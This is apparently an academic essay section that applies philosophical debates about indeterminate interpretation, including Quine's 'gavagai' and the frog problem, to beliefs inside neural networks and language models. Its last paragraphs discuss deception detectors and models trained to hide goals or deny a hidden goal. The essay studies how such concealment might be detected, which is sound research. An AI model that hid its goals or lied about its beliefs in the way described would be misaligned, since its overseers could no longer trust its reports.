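### Equally good interpretations

A similar problem arises in the philosophy of language. In 1960, W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", because the two always appear together. Asking "Is this the same gavagai as that?" won't settle it, since the linguist can also adjust the translation of "same". Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers say and do, and that no further fact makes one of them right.

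Donald Davidson extended this approach to beliefs. An interpreter should assign beliefs and meanings together, in a way that makes the speaker largely rational and mostly right. For Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts what it will do. The argument for indeterminacy is then:

1. A system believes whatever the best interpretation attributes to it.
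2. Two interpretations can be equally good by every relevant standard.
3. No further fact decides between them.
4. So where they differ, the system has no determinate belief.

Some interpretations differ without really disagreeing. Davidson compared such interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. Two truth probes with opposite signs differ only in this way. Dennett allowed for deeper conflicts, in which two interpreters predict a system equally well overall but disagree about particular cases.

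A critic can object that Quine and Davidson considered only behavior, while researchers can inspect everything inside a network. David Lewis's 1974 version of the problem allows for this. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* explains that Lewis's interpreter knows all the physical facts about a person called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Internal evidence can help. When two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, a probe could tell them apart. But such evidence doesn't always leave a single interpretation, since Méloux and colleagues knew every weight in their networks and still found rival interpretations. How indeterminate a language model is therefore seems to be an open empirical question.

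Chalmers proposes *thought logging*, the recording of an AI system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time, as a long-term goal. Such a log would have to record which propositions the system represents and whether it believes, wants or merely supposes them. These distinctions can help rule out rival readings, because a system that wants a war should act differently from one that believes a war has started.

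Chalmers also distinguishes active judgments, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing beliefs, which it would encode in its weights. On this view, a model can believe that Paris is the capital of France while it processes a bus timetable, even if its current activations contain no value for whether that is true. So a missing value in one state is not evidence that the model lacks the belief.

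### What the frog sees

A well-known example in philosophy concerns frogs, which catch flies by snapping at small, dark, moving things, and so also snap at pellets. The activity of the cells that trigger the snap could represent a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving thing.

1. In a frog's natural surroundings, nearly all small dark moving things are flies, and flies are food.
2. The cells therefore carry information about all three, and the frog acts on it in the same way whichever description we choose.
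3. The descriptions disagree about pellets. Snapping at one is a mistake if the cells represent flies, but the cells are right if they represent small dark moving things.
4. Unless something else decides between the descriptions, the content of the cells is indeterminate.

Some philosophers say that evolutionary history determines what the cells represent. On this view, the cells exist because they helped the frog's ancestors catch food, so they represent food. Jerry Fodor objected that this history fits the other descriptions equally well, since snapping at small dark moving things also kept those ancestors alive. Others point out that the frog's visual system sorts things by size and movement, not by nutritional value. This favors "small dark moving thing", but it implies that a frog that swallows pellets has made no perceptual mistake.

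Researchers have an advantage with networks because they can construct cases where two descriptions make different predictions and then observe what the network does. In Jayabahu's game, the true bit and the required answer were always the same for allies, and adding rivals created cases where they differed. But such an experiment can only distinguish descriptions that someone has thought of, and it doesn't always settle what counts as an error. We already know that frogs snap at pellets, for example, but that observation doesn't settle whether they are making a mistake.

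Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, proposes a way to measure how far a network's structure determines what its parts stand for. If R is the representation and I its interpretation, the ambiguity is the conditional entropy

H(I|R) = −Σ p(i, r) log₂ p(i|r),

where the sum runs over all pairs of an interpretation i and a representation r. It is 0 bits if the representation leaves only one interpretation and 3.32 bits if it leaves ten equally likely ones.

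To test this, Lässig trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, shuffled their ten output neurons, and tried to work out from the weights which neuron stood for which digit. He calculated how similar each pair of neurons was, then looked for the ordering, out of 3,628,800 possible ones, that best matched the average pattern in five networks with known labels. This method identified every neuron correctly in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. In networks trained without dropout, it identified 38% of the neurons correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Both kinds of network recognized digits about equally well.

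A score of 38% means the ambiguity is at most 2.9 bits, and it could be much lower with a better method. A score of 100% means the ambiguity is zero, but only relative to the list of ten digits that Lässig supplied. The similarities between neurons can distinguish "3" from "8" but not "the digit 3" from "a shape that people label 3", because the same images fit both descriptions. This is the frog problem again, and the entropy doesn't measure it unless both descriptions are on the list.

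### Standards for belief and labels for deception

Herrmann and Levinstein compare the search for beliefs in language models with decision theory, where researchers measure a person's degrees of belief by, for example, the bets the person would accept. Their four criteria (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) rule out many of the rival readings. The extra gender neuron fails the use criterion. A readout that memorizes its training examples fails the uniformity criterion because it doesn't carry over to new subjects.

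The criteria may still leave more than one candidate. Suppose one readout is right about 95% of known facts but sometimes scores both a statement and its negation above 0.5. Another is right about only 90% but is always consistent. If they disagree about a new statement, the criteria of accuracy and consistency favor different readouts. A realist would say that at most one of them correctly identifies the model's belief. An interpretivist could say that the model has no determinate belief about that statement.

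People who build deception detectors have to take a position on such cases because they need labeled examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda describe a shortage of reliable labels, which exists partly because a false statement isn't necessarily deceptive. To call it deceptive, we have to know that the model believes otherwise and is trying to mislead someone, and both are claims about the content of its internal states. A model that says a closed bridge is open may be lying, mistaken, or playing a character who is mistaken.

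Researchers have tried to get more reliable labels by training models to have particular beliefs or goals and to conceal them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider workarounds valuable but insufficient on their own. A model trained to deny a goal may have learned to hide something it believes about itself, or it may have learned that a denial is the expected reply to that question. If, as with the frog, both descriptions fit all the training examples, a detector can score perfectly on them while tracking either one. The difference would matter when a model lies about something nobody trained it to hide.
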